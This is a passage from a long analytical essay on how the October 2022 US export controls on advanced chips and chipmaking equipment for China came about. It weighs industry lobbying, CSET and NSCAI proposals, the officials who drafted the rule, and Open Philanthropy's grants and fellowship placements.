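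Companies soon used fear of Chinese AI to seek government money and oppose restrictions. Sam Altman of OpenAI invoked a Chinese AGI project that year when he asked intelligence officials for funding. At a 2018 Senate hearing after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. Palantir, which sells data systems to armed forces, and Scale AI pressed for more military spending on AI. Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI received one worth $249 million in 2022.

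By 2024 and 2025 the race with China had become a standard argument against regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race, and OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its advice to the Trump administration on AI policy. Some Republicans agreed. At a September 2025 event, Senator Ted Cruz put beating China ahead of regulating AI, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

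Most of these companies wanted contracts, public money or lighter rules. They were not asking the government to block chip sales to China, and a trade association representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed stronger controls. Much of the promotion came after October 2022. The companies' influence is therefore a strong rival explanation for policies meant to speed up US AI development, such as larger Pentagon budgets, but a weak one for the chip controls.

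Transformer compares what companies said about China with what they wanted and what they received. This comparison is good evidence of who used the argument, when, and what they stood to gain, but it can't show that any official acted because of the argument. The Pentagon might have bought just as much AI if Wang had never mentioned China, since generals had their own reasons to want it.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) offers slightly more direct evidence of persuasion by analysing the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses connected light regulation with American values and rivalry between countries, and several senators then made the same connection. But witnesses often say what they expect senators to like, so the order in which people spoke is at most weak evidence that witnesses persuaded senators.

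Other scholars attribute more of the initiative to the government. In their review of the literature on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks find that state actors and policy pundits largely drove the idea by treating AI as a national-security issue. They present commercial benefit as a charge that critics make. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) likewise says that AI companies "adopted" the national-security framing, which suggests that the companies followed officials as well as led them.

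*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Even if he is right, this does not help to divide responsibility among Americans, because contractors, Republican hawks and safety-motivated advocates are all "US-associated". Transformer's own list of those who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking includes Eric Schmidt, CSET and the research organisation RAND, which Open Philanthropy also funded. An account of how "Silicon Valley" promoted the idea of a race is therefore partly about the safety advocates.

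Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If that is right, the rivalry with China made many policies possible, and anyone with a specific, workable proposal had a good chance of getting it adopted.

### The lobby against the controls

Some of the richest companies in the country stood to lose from export controls. A policy that has to overcome strong opponents is less likely to have been inevitable. The best account of the lobbying is a 2025 reconstruction by The Wire China, based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials.

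Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, the three largest American makers of chipmaking equipment, hired the lobbyist Bruce Mehlman's firm. They sent Congress and federal agencies many letters arguing that the restrictions put them at a disadvantage to foreign competitors. They also cooperated enough to convince many officials that narrow rules would be enough, and they kept much of their Chinese business.

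Nvidia was less flexible. "They wanted no line to be drawn," a former senior Commerce official said, adding that a different approach might have given the company more say over where the line fell. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21% to 13% between 2022 and 2024, although the company's sales there almost tripled.

For the October 2022 controls, this opposition is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of it came after the White House announced them, so the original rule did not face a full lobbying campaign. The scale of the rule surprised Nvidia, and the White House began receiving many calls from companies almost immediately after the announcement.

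While drafting the October 2023 revision of the chip export controls, officials argued for months over how powerful a chip Nvidia could sell to China. Raimondo's Commerce Department proposed to allow one "basically equivalent" to the A800, the slower chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but three other agencies and the White House rejected the idea. Former CSET staff held White House posts in these years, so the advocates may have contributed to that result. But the other agencies wanted a strict limit too, so it evidently had support well beyond one group of colleagues.

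Before 2022, commercial interests seem to have prevailed more quietly, through routine licensing. McCaul's committee later accused BIS of "too often" putting single companies' commercial considerations before national security. McCaul was not a neutral judge, but the denial rate for SMIC fits his complaint. It was below 1%, even though the company was on the Entity List.

A strict rule therefore probably needed determined people inside the government, but they did not have to be motivated by AI safety. Pompeo and Kupperman had already prevailed over ASML's commercial interest in one very valuable sale by pressing a foreign government that was free to refuse.

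### From named companies to a whole country

Given the record since 2015, the safest forecast of American policy in January 2021 would have been more additions to the Entity List. Those did come first. In April 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) listed seven more Chinese organisations connected with supercomputing, including Phytium and the national centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou.

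The measures kept growing because each one left gaps, which officials tried to close by widening the next. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that the first Huawei restrictions were "a humbling experience", because suppliers said that their goods had never been shipped from the United States and so were not American exports. Officials responded in 2020 by extending the foreign direct product rule. McCaul and Cotton applied the same reasoning to the practice of restricting companies by name. Taken far enough, that reasoning leads to rules for all of China.

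Some parts of the 2022 controls had much clearer precedents than others. BIS had listed four supercomputing bodies in 2015 and seven more in 2021, so a rule covering every Chinese supercomputer was a fairly short step. The equipment controls had clear precedents in the ASML campaign, the SMIC threshold and the Republican letters. The rule on Americans who helped advanced Chinese factories had weaker precedents, because the earlier measures covered goods, software and technology, not people's work.

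The limits on AI chips are the hardest to explain by extrapolating from earlier policy. In 2015 the government kept fast processors from a few institutions it suspected of nuclear weapons work. In 2022 it restricted chips above certain performance levels for every buyer in China, including companies that wanted them for shopping websites or translation. None of the measures from 2015 to 2020 came close to that, and neither did the letters from McCaul and his colleagues. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls the 2022 controls "a decisive shift" because they directly targeted the compute behind the most advanced AI.

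The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* gives the advocates' ideas a central role. It argues that a general worry in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI became a specific worry that China might reach AGI first, and that this led to the controls. Estevez's explanation, that better chips mean better weapons, requires no belief in AGI. Both explanations could be true of different officials working on the same rule. But the military argument had existed since at least 2015 without leading to a countrywide limit on AI chips, so something else had probably changed by 2022. It could have been the advocates' arguments about compute, or the progress of AI itself, which made the chips more valuable to any military planner.

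The earlier measures also helped those who wanted to go further. Chris McGuire, who led research at the NSCAI, recalled that the Trump administration had "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools to cut the Chinese off". Without the Huawei measures, a proposal to cover all of China would have relied on a legal instrument untested on this scale. The officials who built that instrument therefore contributed to the 2022 controls by the NESS test, regardless of what the advocates added.

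China's conduct affected the timing of the controls. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China sent warships and almost two hundred aircraft towards the island. A former official told The Wire China that this created an "enabling environment" for controls that were already well under way.

Without the advocates, tougher rules on chipmaking equipment and supercomputers would probably have arrived within a few years. A countrywide limit on AI chips is more doubtful, though it might have come soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made their value obvious. Even a short delay could have mattered, because Nvidia was preparing in 2022 for full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. A year later, those companies might have owned many H100s, and Nvidia would have had a bigger Chinese business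 to defend and more warning that it needed to defend it.

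## How the October 2022 chip controls were made

The written record begins after Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, when BIS asked the public which emerging technologies it should control, with AI among the candidates. CSET (2019) replied on January 10, 2019, in a letter to Matthew Borman, the Commerce Department's deputy assistant secretary for export controls. The letter warned of risks to national and global security if democracies lost their lead in AI. Safety-motivated advocates were therefore in touch with BIS almost four years before the October 2022 controls, but BIS had raised the subject first.

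### What the advocates asked for

Over the next two years CSET's researchers came to favour controls on the machines that make chips. Flynn (2020) compared the possible targets in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*. He thought general AI software was a hopeless target, because companies give it away and want people everywhere to use it. Chipmaking equipment looked much better, because American, Japanese and Dutch firms sold 94% of it, and the machines are so large and hard to copy that smuggling or stealing the technology would be difficult.

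Flynn opposed broad controls on AI chips "at this time". He argued that if China could still buy chipmaking equipment, a chip ban would push it to make its own chips, and the United States would lose both sales and leverage. His example was TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer built with locally designed processors after export controls blocked Intel's. It was the world's fastest for two years. Flynn thought chip controls could become effective once equipment controls were in place.

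Two months later, Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, turned the idea into a plan. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands would stop licensing sales to China of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, capable of working at 45 nanometres or below. They estimated that China's share of world chipmaking capacity, adjusted for quality, would fall from 3% to 0.2%. China would then have to import its advanced chips, and the exporting countries could refuse to supply its army and surveillance agencies while selling to everyone else. The plan would extend a step the Dutch had already taken by refusing to renew ASML's licence, which Khan and Flynn called a "commendable start".

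Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, took the proposal to Congress that September. In a single sentence of *Testimony before the House Budget Committee*, Matheny (2020) asked for multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment, citing Khan and Flynn in a footnote. Most of his testimony was about other things, such as residency for foreign scientists, computing power for small companies and federal research money.

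The most detailed version was Khan's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (January 2021), which set out eight options and a decision tree for choosing among them. Khan also compared possible cut-offs. At 45 nanometres, the best chips China could still make would cost 25 times as much to produce and run as the most advanced ones, but equipment makers would risk losing a Chinese market that he projected at $9.6 billion for 2021. At 16 nanometres, the market at risk fell to $1.1 billion, but China's chips would cost only five times as much as the most advanced ones. Khan thought a limit of 28 or 16 nanometres would stay effective for longer than one of 45.

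Khan attached two conditions to the controls. They "should not be applied" unless every country that produced a controlled item joined in, and China's civilian buyers should still get their chips. Those buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, and Khan feared that losing their business could permanently damage the industry the policy was meant to protect.

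The final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), published in 2021, included a *Blueprint for Action* that called on the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to refuse by default to sell China two kinds of advanced lithography machine. It warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips could make the United States less competitive. For high-end AI chips, the commission wanted companies to certify that the chips were not for uses such as mass surveillance, and to report their sales to China. Its broader goal was to keep the United States two generations ahead of China in chips. Adopting that goal would have turned a longstanding practice among regulators into official policy, according to The Financial Express's *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*.

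The commission's equipment proposal is very close to Khan's. Both listed resist processing tools, light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers among the related items to control, and both also proposed working with Japan and Britain to control atomic layer etching tools. Matheny sat on the commission while he was running CSET. The two documents probably share a source, so they should not count as independent arguments for equipment controls. The commission did give the proposal official standing, because Congress had created it.

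### What BIS issued

The October 2022 controls followed some of this advice and contradicted the rest.

| | Proposals of 2020 and 2021 | October 2022 controls |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Khan and NSCAI: refuse licences by default, above all for lithography machines | Refuse licences by default to Chinese-owned factories making advanced chips |
| Chips | Khan: sell to civilian buyers, refuse the military, supercomputer centres and human-rights abusers | Refuse advanced AI chips by default, whoever the buyer is |
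| Country-wide scope | For equipment, but not for chips | For both |
| Foreign direct product rule | Khan: one option, for narrow use | Applied to AI chips, supercomputers and 28 listed organisations |
| Allied consent | Khan: all producing countries, or no controls | The United States acted alone |

The equipment controls look much like the advocates' plan. Khan had suggested sparing factories in China that belonged to American or allied companies, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it would judge licences for multinationals' factories case by case. Khan had also wanted to use controls on technical data to stop foreign firms from repairing machines that China had already bought, whereas BIS restricted what American citizens and companies could do. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, called this restriction a "quiet masterstroke". They explained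 that BIS had applied a power meant to stop Americans from helping with weapons of mass destruction to ordinary chip factories. Wolf was a fellow at CSET when he wrote this, but BIS does not seem to have taken the approach from Khan's paper.

The equipment controls also lacked joint action with the Netherlands and Japan. Khan considered this most important and had insisted on it to keep foreign companies from replacing American suppliers. Dutch and Japanese companies make the lithography machines, but their governments had not agreed to new limits. BIS therefore restricted American machines for which no foreign substitute yet existed. Rasser and Wolf thought that Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASM International of the Netherlands could supply replacements within months.

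On chips, BIS did what the papers had advised against. Khan's proposal depended on distinguishing dangerous buyers from harmless ones. Rasser and Wolf write that the 2022 rule rested on the opposite reasoning, that China's ability to make advanced chips and supercomputers is itself a threat, "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use". They also note that the controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same computing power abroad. Khan had called such renting a "backdoor" and proposed vetting cloud companies' largest customers.

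### From the transition to October 7

The Wire China, which interviewed officials, reports that during the transition of late 2020 and early 2021, people who would soon staff the new administration were told to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment. The article does not say who told them. By the end of 2021, Matheny, Saif Khan, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan had moved from CSET into the administration, and Chris McGuire had joined from the NSCAI. They worked in the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

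Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, backed the work, and the group turned its ideas into a plan to limit the flow of equipment to China. It then extended the plan to AI chips, using the foreign direct product rule to bind foreign sellers. Several former officials called Chhabra a key architect of the policy. He had to win the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. A former Commerce official said that Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in", and that the team stretched existing law "as far as it could go".

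The plan was well advanced by December 2021, when Russian troops were massing on Ukraine's border. According to two people familiar with the matter, Sullivan asked at a Christmas party why the United States should not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. The United States first used the measure it had designed for China on Russia, applying the foreign direct product rule immediately after the invasion in February 2022. By the time of the chip controls, it had some experience of applying the rule to a whole economy.

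Biden told his staff to pursue the controls but to "use a scalpel" and keep them narrow, and Sullivan spoke of a "small yard" with a "high fence". But four people remembered Biden saying "go for the jugular" about economic and technological competition with China in general. He had approved the controls by early 2022.

Officials did not publish the controls for months, partly because talks with Japan and the Netherlands were going slowly. Rasser and Wolf say those talks had been under way since Biden's inauguration. China's military exercises after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 then made the matter more urgent. A former official said the exercises had "clarified" the need to move quickly, but that the controls were not a direct response to them. The same month, officials privately told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. Biden had decided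 to impose the controls about half a year before Pelosi's visit, so the visit cannot explain that decision.

Sullivan gave the public reasoning for the controls in a speech at a Washington think tank on September 16, 2022. He said the United States had long tried to stay "a couple of generations ahead" in technologies such as semiconductors, but that this was no longer enough and the country should now "maintain as large of a lead as possible". This goal was more ambitious than that of the NSCAI, which had proposed a year and a half earlier to make the two-generation lead official policy.

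BIS issued the rule three weeks later, though the allies still had not joined. Estevez said that month, "We had the rule ready and we decided to execute it." By the end of January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to follow.

Many of The Wire China's sources spoke anonymously, and the article does not show which of them belonged to the team they were describing. People who worked on a famous policy may exaggerate their colleagues' part in it, and officials who disliked the policy have reason to blame a few zealots. In late 2022, Slesinger also guessed, in *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars, Farewell My Concubine*, that a small team was driving the controls, probably at the National Security Council or the science office. He had worked in government but said he had no inside knowledge, so his guess adds only a little support for the article's account.

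### Three explanations

At least three explanations fit the outline of this history.

- The advocates caused the controls, which would not have existed without them.
- The advocates shaped and hastened controls that the government already wanted.
- Senior officials hired the advocates because they already agreed with them, and would otherwise have found other people to do the same work.

Advocates' influence seems to differ between the equipment controls and the chip controls. Washington was already trying to keep advanced equipment from China before CSET opened, as the ASML campaign showed. American Affairs describes China hawks in the administration at the time who saw American dominance in chip-design software and chipmaking tools as "a key policy lever". Because the basic aim of the equipment controls predates CSET, advocates can't have been its source.

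The instruction during the transition also suggests this. If someone senior ordered work on equipment before Biden took office, the new administration probably wanted these controls already and chose staff who could write them. But that person may have got the idea from CSET, since Khan and Flynn had published their plan seven months before the election. The NSCAI's final report came out after the inauguration, so it cannot have prompted the instruction, although its staff may have been making the argument in private. This evidence would be much more useful if it identified who gave the instruction. An instruction from Sullivan would suggest that demand came from the top, while one from Chhabra would suggest that the advocates had given themselves the task.

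The evidence that the advocates had influence is stronger for AI chips. The instruction covered equipment, and The Wire China describes the chip controls as an extension of that plan. Neither the earlier measures nor the Republican letters had gone that far. So the extension appears to have emerged while the former CSET and NSCAI staff were working on the plan, and the officials who describe the process say these staff, especially Chhabra, were central to it.

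The advocates seem to have affected the chip rule mainly as officials, and only indirectly through their CSET papers. If officials had simply adopted the papers' recommendations, Chinese companies could have gone on buying AI chips for civilian use. The controls were stricter. Perhaps the former researchers changed their minds in office, where they had access to intelligence and could see how fast Nvidia's chips were improving. Perhaps they had favoured stricter controls all along but thought it unwise to say so, or more senior officials pushed them further. Khan did come to defend strict limits, telling The Wire China in 2025 that selling China unlimited numbers of a weakened version of Nvidia's next chip would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy".

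Another team might have made the same extension. A president who wanted aggressive action would probably have welcomed it from anyone, and any Pentagon analyst who understood what the chips could do could have made the military case. The use of the foreign direct product rule against Russia might also have suggested it. But Sullivan's remark at the Christmas party implies that the China plan inspired the Russian measure, so without the team that precedent might have come later or not at all.

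There is better evidence that the advocates sped things up. By March 2021, the Commerce Department had not identified a single technology to control under the 2018 law, as the NSCAI complained. BIS worked at that pace when nobody at the White House was pushing it. The team that arrived in 2021 got a much larger and more contentious rule to the president in about a year. A different group of determined officials might have done the same, but BIS on its own would probably have taken considerably longer.

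The decision to act without allies is harder to attribute. It broke Khan's most explicit condition, which is evidence against the idea that he and his former colleagues were simply carrying out their published programme. But officials tried for well over a year to meet that condition, and gave up only when the H100 was about to enter full production and further delay seemed more dangerous than acting alone.

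The record best supports the view that the advocates shaped and hastened the controls. They mostly affected the speed and detail of the equipment controls, because the government already aimed to restrict equipment. Without the advocates, the chip controls might not have existed in 2022. A dated internal options paper from 2021, with a named author, that proposed the country-wide chip limit would do more to settle the question than further comparisons of published texts.

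### Similar words and shared careers

Jacobin's claim that CSET carefully directed the controls rests largely on similarities between BIS's language and CSET's papers, and on the careers of the people involved. The magazine's first article on the subject, *Longtermists are pushing a new cold war with China*, quotes BIS as saying that China was using supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons and to monitor its citizens. According to the article, this language could easily have come from a CSET paper.

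It could also have come from BIS, which had linked Chinese supercomputers to nuclear weapons in 2015, or from the Republican letter of April 2021 about hypersonic weapons. Other think tanks made similar proposals. CNAS, a Washington defence institute, recommended working with allies to deepen controls on chipmaking equipment.

Khan, the NSCAI and BIS all used 16 nanometres as a threshold, but this doesn't establish that BIS took the number from either of the others. Rasser and Wolf explain that at about this size manufacturers have to switch from flat transistors to three-dimensional ones, which are much harder to make. Any engineer advising BIS might therefore have suggested the same threshold.

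In January 2021 Khan wrote that by controlling its own equipment, the United States would put more "skin in the game" and so encourage the Netherlands and Japan to cooperate. In October 2022 Estevez used the same phrase to explain why the United States had gone first. Khan had by then worked in the White House for more than a year, so he may well have brought the reasoning with him. But the phrase is common, and offering a sacrifice of one's own is an obvious way to bargain with allies. The match is therefore weak evidence of influence, though stronger than the passage about supercomputers.

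The rule resembled CSET's published advice but departed from it on two important points. CSET's papers advised Washington to keep selling chips for civilian use and not to act alone on equipment. BIS probably would not have rejected this advice if CSET had been directing the rule. It is more plausible that former CSET staff had a large part in writing the rule but that CSET as an institution did not control it. Jacobin barely distinguishes between the staff's influence and institutional control.

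These officials' careers are evidence that they had the opportunity to shape the controls. Transformer, citing a report in WIRED, likewise traces the key work to Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan, although it mistakenly says that the 2022 controls covered model weights. But the same careers would also fit an administration that picked people who already agreed with it. Before he founded CSET, Matheny had run the intelligence agencies' advanced research organisation and worked on AI strategy under both Obama and Trump. The Senate intelligence committee appointed him to the NSCAI in 2018. An administration looking for an expert on technology and security had good reasons to hire him apart from his work at CSET. Khan's best-known qualification, however, was his work there on chip supply chains.

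### Fear of AGI or of the Chinese military

In The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls, traces their central idea to people who worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He says they noticed that governments could restrict computing power and might therefore use it to govern a dangerous technology. He mentions early papers by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark. In his account, the worry about misuse narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022. He adds that former CSET officials "heavily influenced Sullivan's thinking" on China and technology.

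Triolo's dates are too late. Khan and Flynn were already writing about China in the spring of 2020, and even then the two concerns were hard to separate. Triolo also traces the controls to Washington's growing interest in "choke points", technologies that a rival needs and only a few countries can supply. The campaign against ASML's sale had used a choke point without any help from alignment researchers. He cites no drafting document for the claim about Sullivan, who may have reached similar views on his own.

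Khan's 2021 paper nonetheless gives some support for the link. In a box headed as a proposal for AI governance, he recommended that the United States and its allies monitor sales of the chips needed to train the most advanced AI systems, so that they could cut off any developer whose recklessness might start "a race to the bottom compromising safety in advanced systems". This is recognisably the concern of AI safety researchers, but the proposal is much narrower than the October 2022 rule, since Khan wanted governments to act against developers found to be unsafe, unethical or working for the military.

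Khan's connections also show that he had met the argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic. With seven others, he co-wrote *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung et al., 2021), a review of the tools that the US government could use to shape AI development. The report came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, and its acknowledgements thank Matheny and Flynn. These connections do not show that Khan believed the argument or had it in mind when he worked on the rule.

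Most of the other documents give ordinary security reasons. BIS justified the controls on military and human-rights grounds, and Estevez has explained them in military terms. Khan and Flynn wrote about weapons and surveillance. Matheny's testimony did not mention human extinction, though he did ask Congress to fund AI safety research. These omissions are only weak evidence about motive. A legal justification has to fit the powers Congress has given BIS, and an official worried about AGI in 2022 had good reason to talk about missiles instead, because many colleagues would have found AGI far-fetched.

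The rule's design might reveal more about its motives than its stated reasons do, but two of its features are ambiguous. One is a limit on how fast chips exchange data, which matters both for training very large models on thousands of linked chips and for the supercomputers used to simulate nuclear weapons. The other is that the rule covered all of China. Someone afraid of AGI would want to restrict civilian AI companies because they train the largest models, but someone afraid of China's army might restrict them as well, because the army had been getting chips through intermediaries.

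Two features of the rule fit the military explanation better. It also covered factories making memory chips for ordinary storage, which suggests a wider aim than slowing the largest AI models. And it left Chinese companies free to train models on rented computers abroad. A drafter worried chiefly about AGI would have wanted to close that gap, which Khan had pointed out in print. However, he had also noted that the existing controls did not cover renting computing power because it involved no export of chips, so the team may have lacked the legal means to close the gap.

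Sullivan's speech is open to both readings. Seeking the largest possible lead makes particular sense to someone who thinks the first country to build AGI will gain a decisive advantage. But according to Triolo, Sullivan was speaking of a group of technologies that included microelectronics and quantum information systems as well as AI, so his reasoning did not depend on AGI. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the second Trump administration's AI plan, told The Wire China that the controls were really about economic competition and that the military purpose was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". Ball did not work on the 2022 rule and was giving his own view.

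More recent statements mention advanced AI much more openly. In 2025 Sullivan said that frontier AI would bring "strategic, military, and intelligence advantages" that America should never surrender to China. When President Trump decided in December 2025 to license sales of certain advanced chips, former Biden officials immediately objected. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argues that their case depends on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arriving soon. They may have believed by 2026 that it would, but Biden had approved the controls in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and some of the same officials may have started taking superintelligence seriously only afterwards.

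## Grants, staff placements and rules on computing power

Several officials who worked on the October 2022 controls had come from CSET, which got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, largely finance Open Philanthropy. It published the size, date and purpose of its grants, so the financial record is much fuller than the record of who drafted which rule.

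### The grants

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch CSET. According to the funder's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Jason Matheny was "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies", and leaders in defence and intelligence respected him. Open Philanthropy thought national-security officials cared too much about technological superiority, and feared that "single-minded pursuit" of it could make accidents and arms races much worse. It hoped better advice would make the government more careful.

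Open Philanthropy was therefore not trying to start a race with China, but its grant could still have contributed to one. Less than four years later, former CSET staff helped write controls that Jake Sullivan justified by saying the US needed as large a lead as possible.

Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. He moved to the White House in March 2021, and that August Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.92 million (CSET put the grant at $42 million), so it evidently trusted the centre without him. Matheny left the White House in June 2022 and became president of RAND, a research organisation that has advised the US military since the 1940s. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to spend at his discretion, and had made five more gifts on similar terms by May 2025.

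| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million | Launch, over five years |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million | General support |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.9 million | General support, over three years |
| January 2022 | Fellowship that became Horizon | $2.9 million | First group of fellows |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Policy training and a research fund |
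| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Emerging technology projects |
| April 2024 | RAND | $2.5 million | Policy training and a research fund |
| Summer 2024 | RAND | $11 million, in two gifts | Several projects, including a technology and security centre |
| May 2025 | RAND | $2.5 million | Several projects, including a China research centre |

The RAND gifts in the table add up to $32 million. Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $14 million for work on biosecurity. Details of the other gifts come from web pages published by Open Philanthropy, such as *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, and by Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, such as *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

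Money cannot have paid for work that was already finished, so the dates rule out some influence. The first CSET grant came before CSET's chip papers and the October 2022 controls, so it could have contributed to both. The RAND gifts all came too late to affect those controls. Half of the $32 million also came too late to affect President Biden's reporting order of October 30, 2023, and the $10.5 million arrived in the month he signed it.

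### Fellows and officials

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays people with technical knowledge to work in government offices and think tanks. It grew out of a fellowship that Open Philanthropy ran itself. Open Philanthropy set aside $2,869,940 for that fellowship in January 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or federal agencies.

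In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* drew public attention to these placements. The three senators leading AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to make companies get a licence before building advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments, and at RAND and CSET.

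Two later placements involved export controls. One fellow did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at BIS, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025). Both were offered jobs to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, also hosted a fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make chip companies serve American customers before foreign ones. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Even if the fellow wrote the bill, Banks may have already wanted one like it and chosen a fellow who knew about chips.

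Horizon denies that it promotes any policy. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that it does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or send them to particular congressional offices. But an Open Philanthropy document last updated in August 2022 described the programme as open to candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed "ideological diversity" and required no particular worldview. Such wording would attract people already worried about AI, even without screening. Someone close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that fellows disagree about both export controls and effective altruism. Horizon has placed fellows with nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices.

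Horizon's funding has also broadened, but it is hard to tell by how much. According to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, tax filings record $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024, including $11.8 million from Good Ventures. Much of the rest came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from donors the filings do not name.

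Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. Many might have done so anyway, since people who apply for a policy fellowship usually want a policy career. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would better show the programme's effect.

The most important placements were made outside Horizon. Documents released in 2026 show that Matheny used the same 1970 law to bring Ben Buchanan from CSET to the White House. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it every month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Taxpayers therefore paid for his White House work, while the grants had funded only CSET. The article confuses the China chip controls with the AI Diffusion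 rule when it describes what President Trump rescinded, but the hiring documents still show one official from the network choosing another. Matheny's own appointment may therefore have had a larger effect than his work alone.

Buchanan told the newspaper that he followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". Saif Khan, who wrote CSET's most detailed chip paper, moved from the National Security Council to become the Commerce Secretary's principal adviser on AI policy, according to IFP's *Saif Khan*.

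### Anthropic and an alliance of democracies

Anthropic has close ties to the same network. Politico reported that Moskovitz invested in its $124 million funding round in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended several of the grants in the table, sat on Anthropic's board. In September 2023, Matheny joined its five-member Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out his view of China in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He proposed an "entente" in which a group of democracies would expand their AI quickly while denying rivals the chips to do the same. The group would then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, and confront them with a superior military if they did not. Amodei credited the strategy to a RAND draft, so his essay and RAND's work are not two independent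 arguments for export controls. The connections between Anthropic, RAND and their shared backer also make it risky to count their agreement on other questions as separate evidence.

In January 2025 Amodei praised the approach of the AI Diffusion rule in a *Wall Street Journal* article written with Matt Pottinger, the Trump official whom Alan Estevez credited with helping to stop the ASML sale. Anthropic also wrote to the new Trump administration asking it to keep the export controls. This advocacy came at least two years after the original controls of October 2022, so at most it helped to extend and defend them.

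Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would have reason to ask for export controls whether it feared Chinese AI or only Chinese competition. Its positions reveal more about its motives when safety and profit conflict. The Diffusion rule's limits on foreign data centres affected cloud companies such as Amazon, which had planned to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Support for limits on a major investor is some evidence that Amodei meant what he said, though a rule that kept data centres in the United States may also have suited Anthropic, which needed a lot of them.

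Moskovitz's investment raises the same difficulty for the funder. He said in 2023 that any returns would go to philanthropy, and in 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. Critics of licensing argued that it would protect the largest AI companies from competitors. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that rules for the most powerful models impose costs on those same companies. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Matheny and others at RAND were then recommending it, so the network had no single position on licensing.

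### The reporting order of 2023

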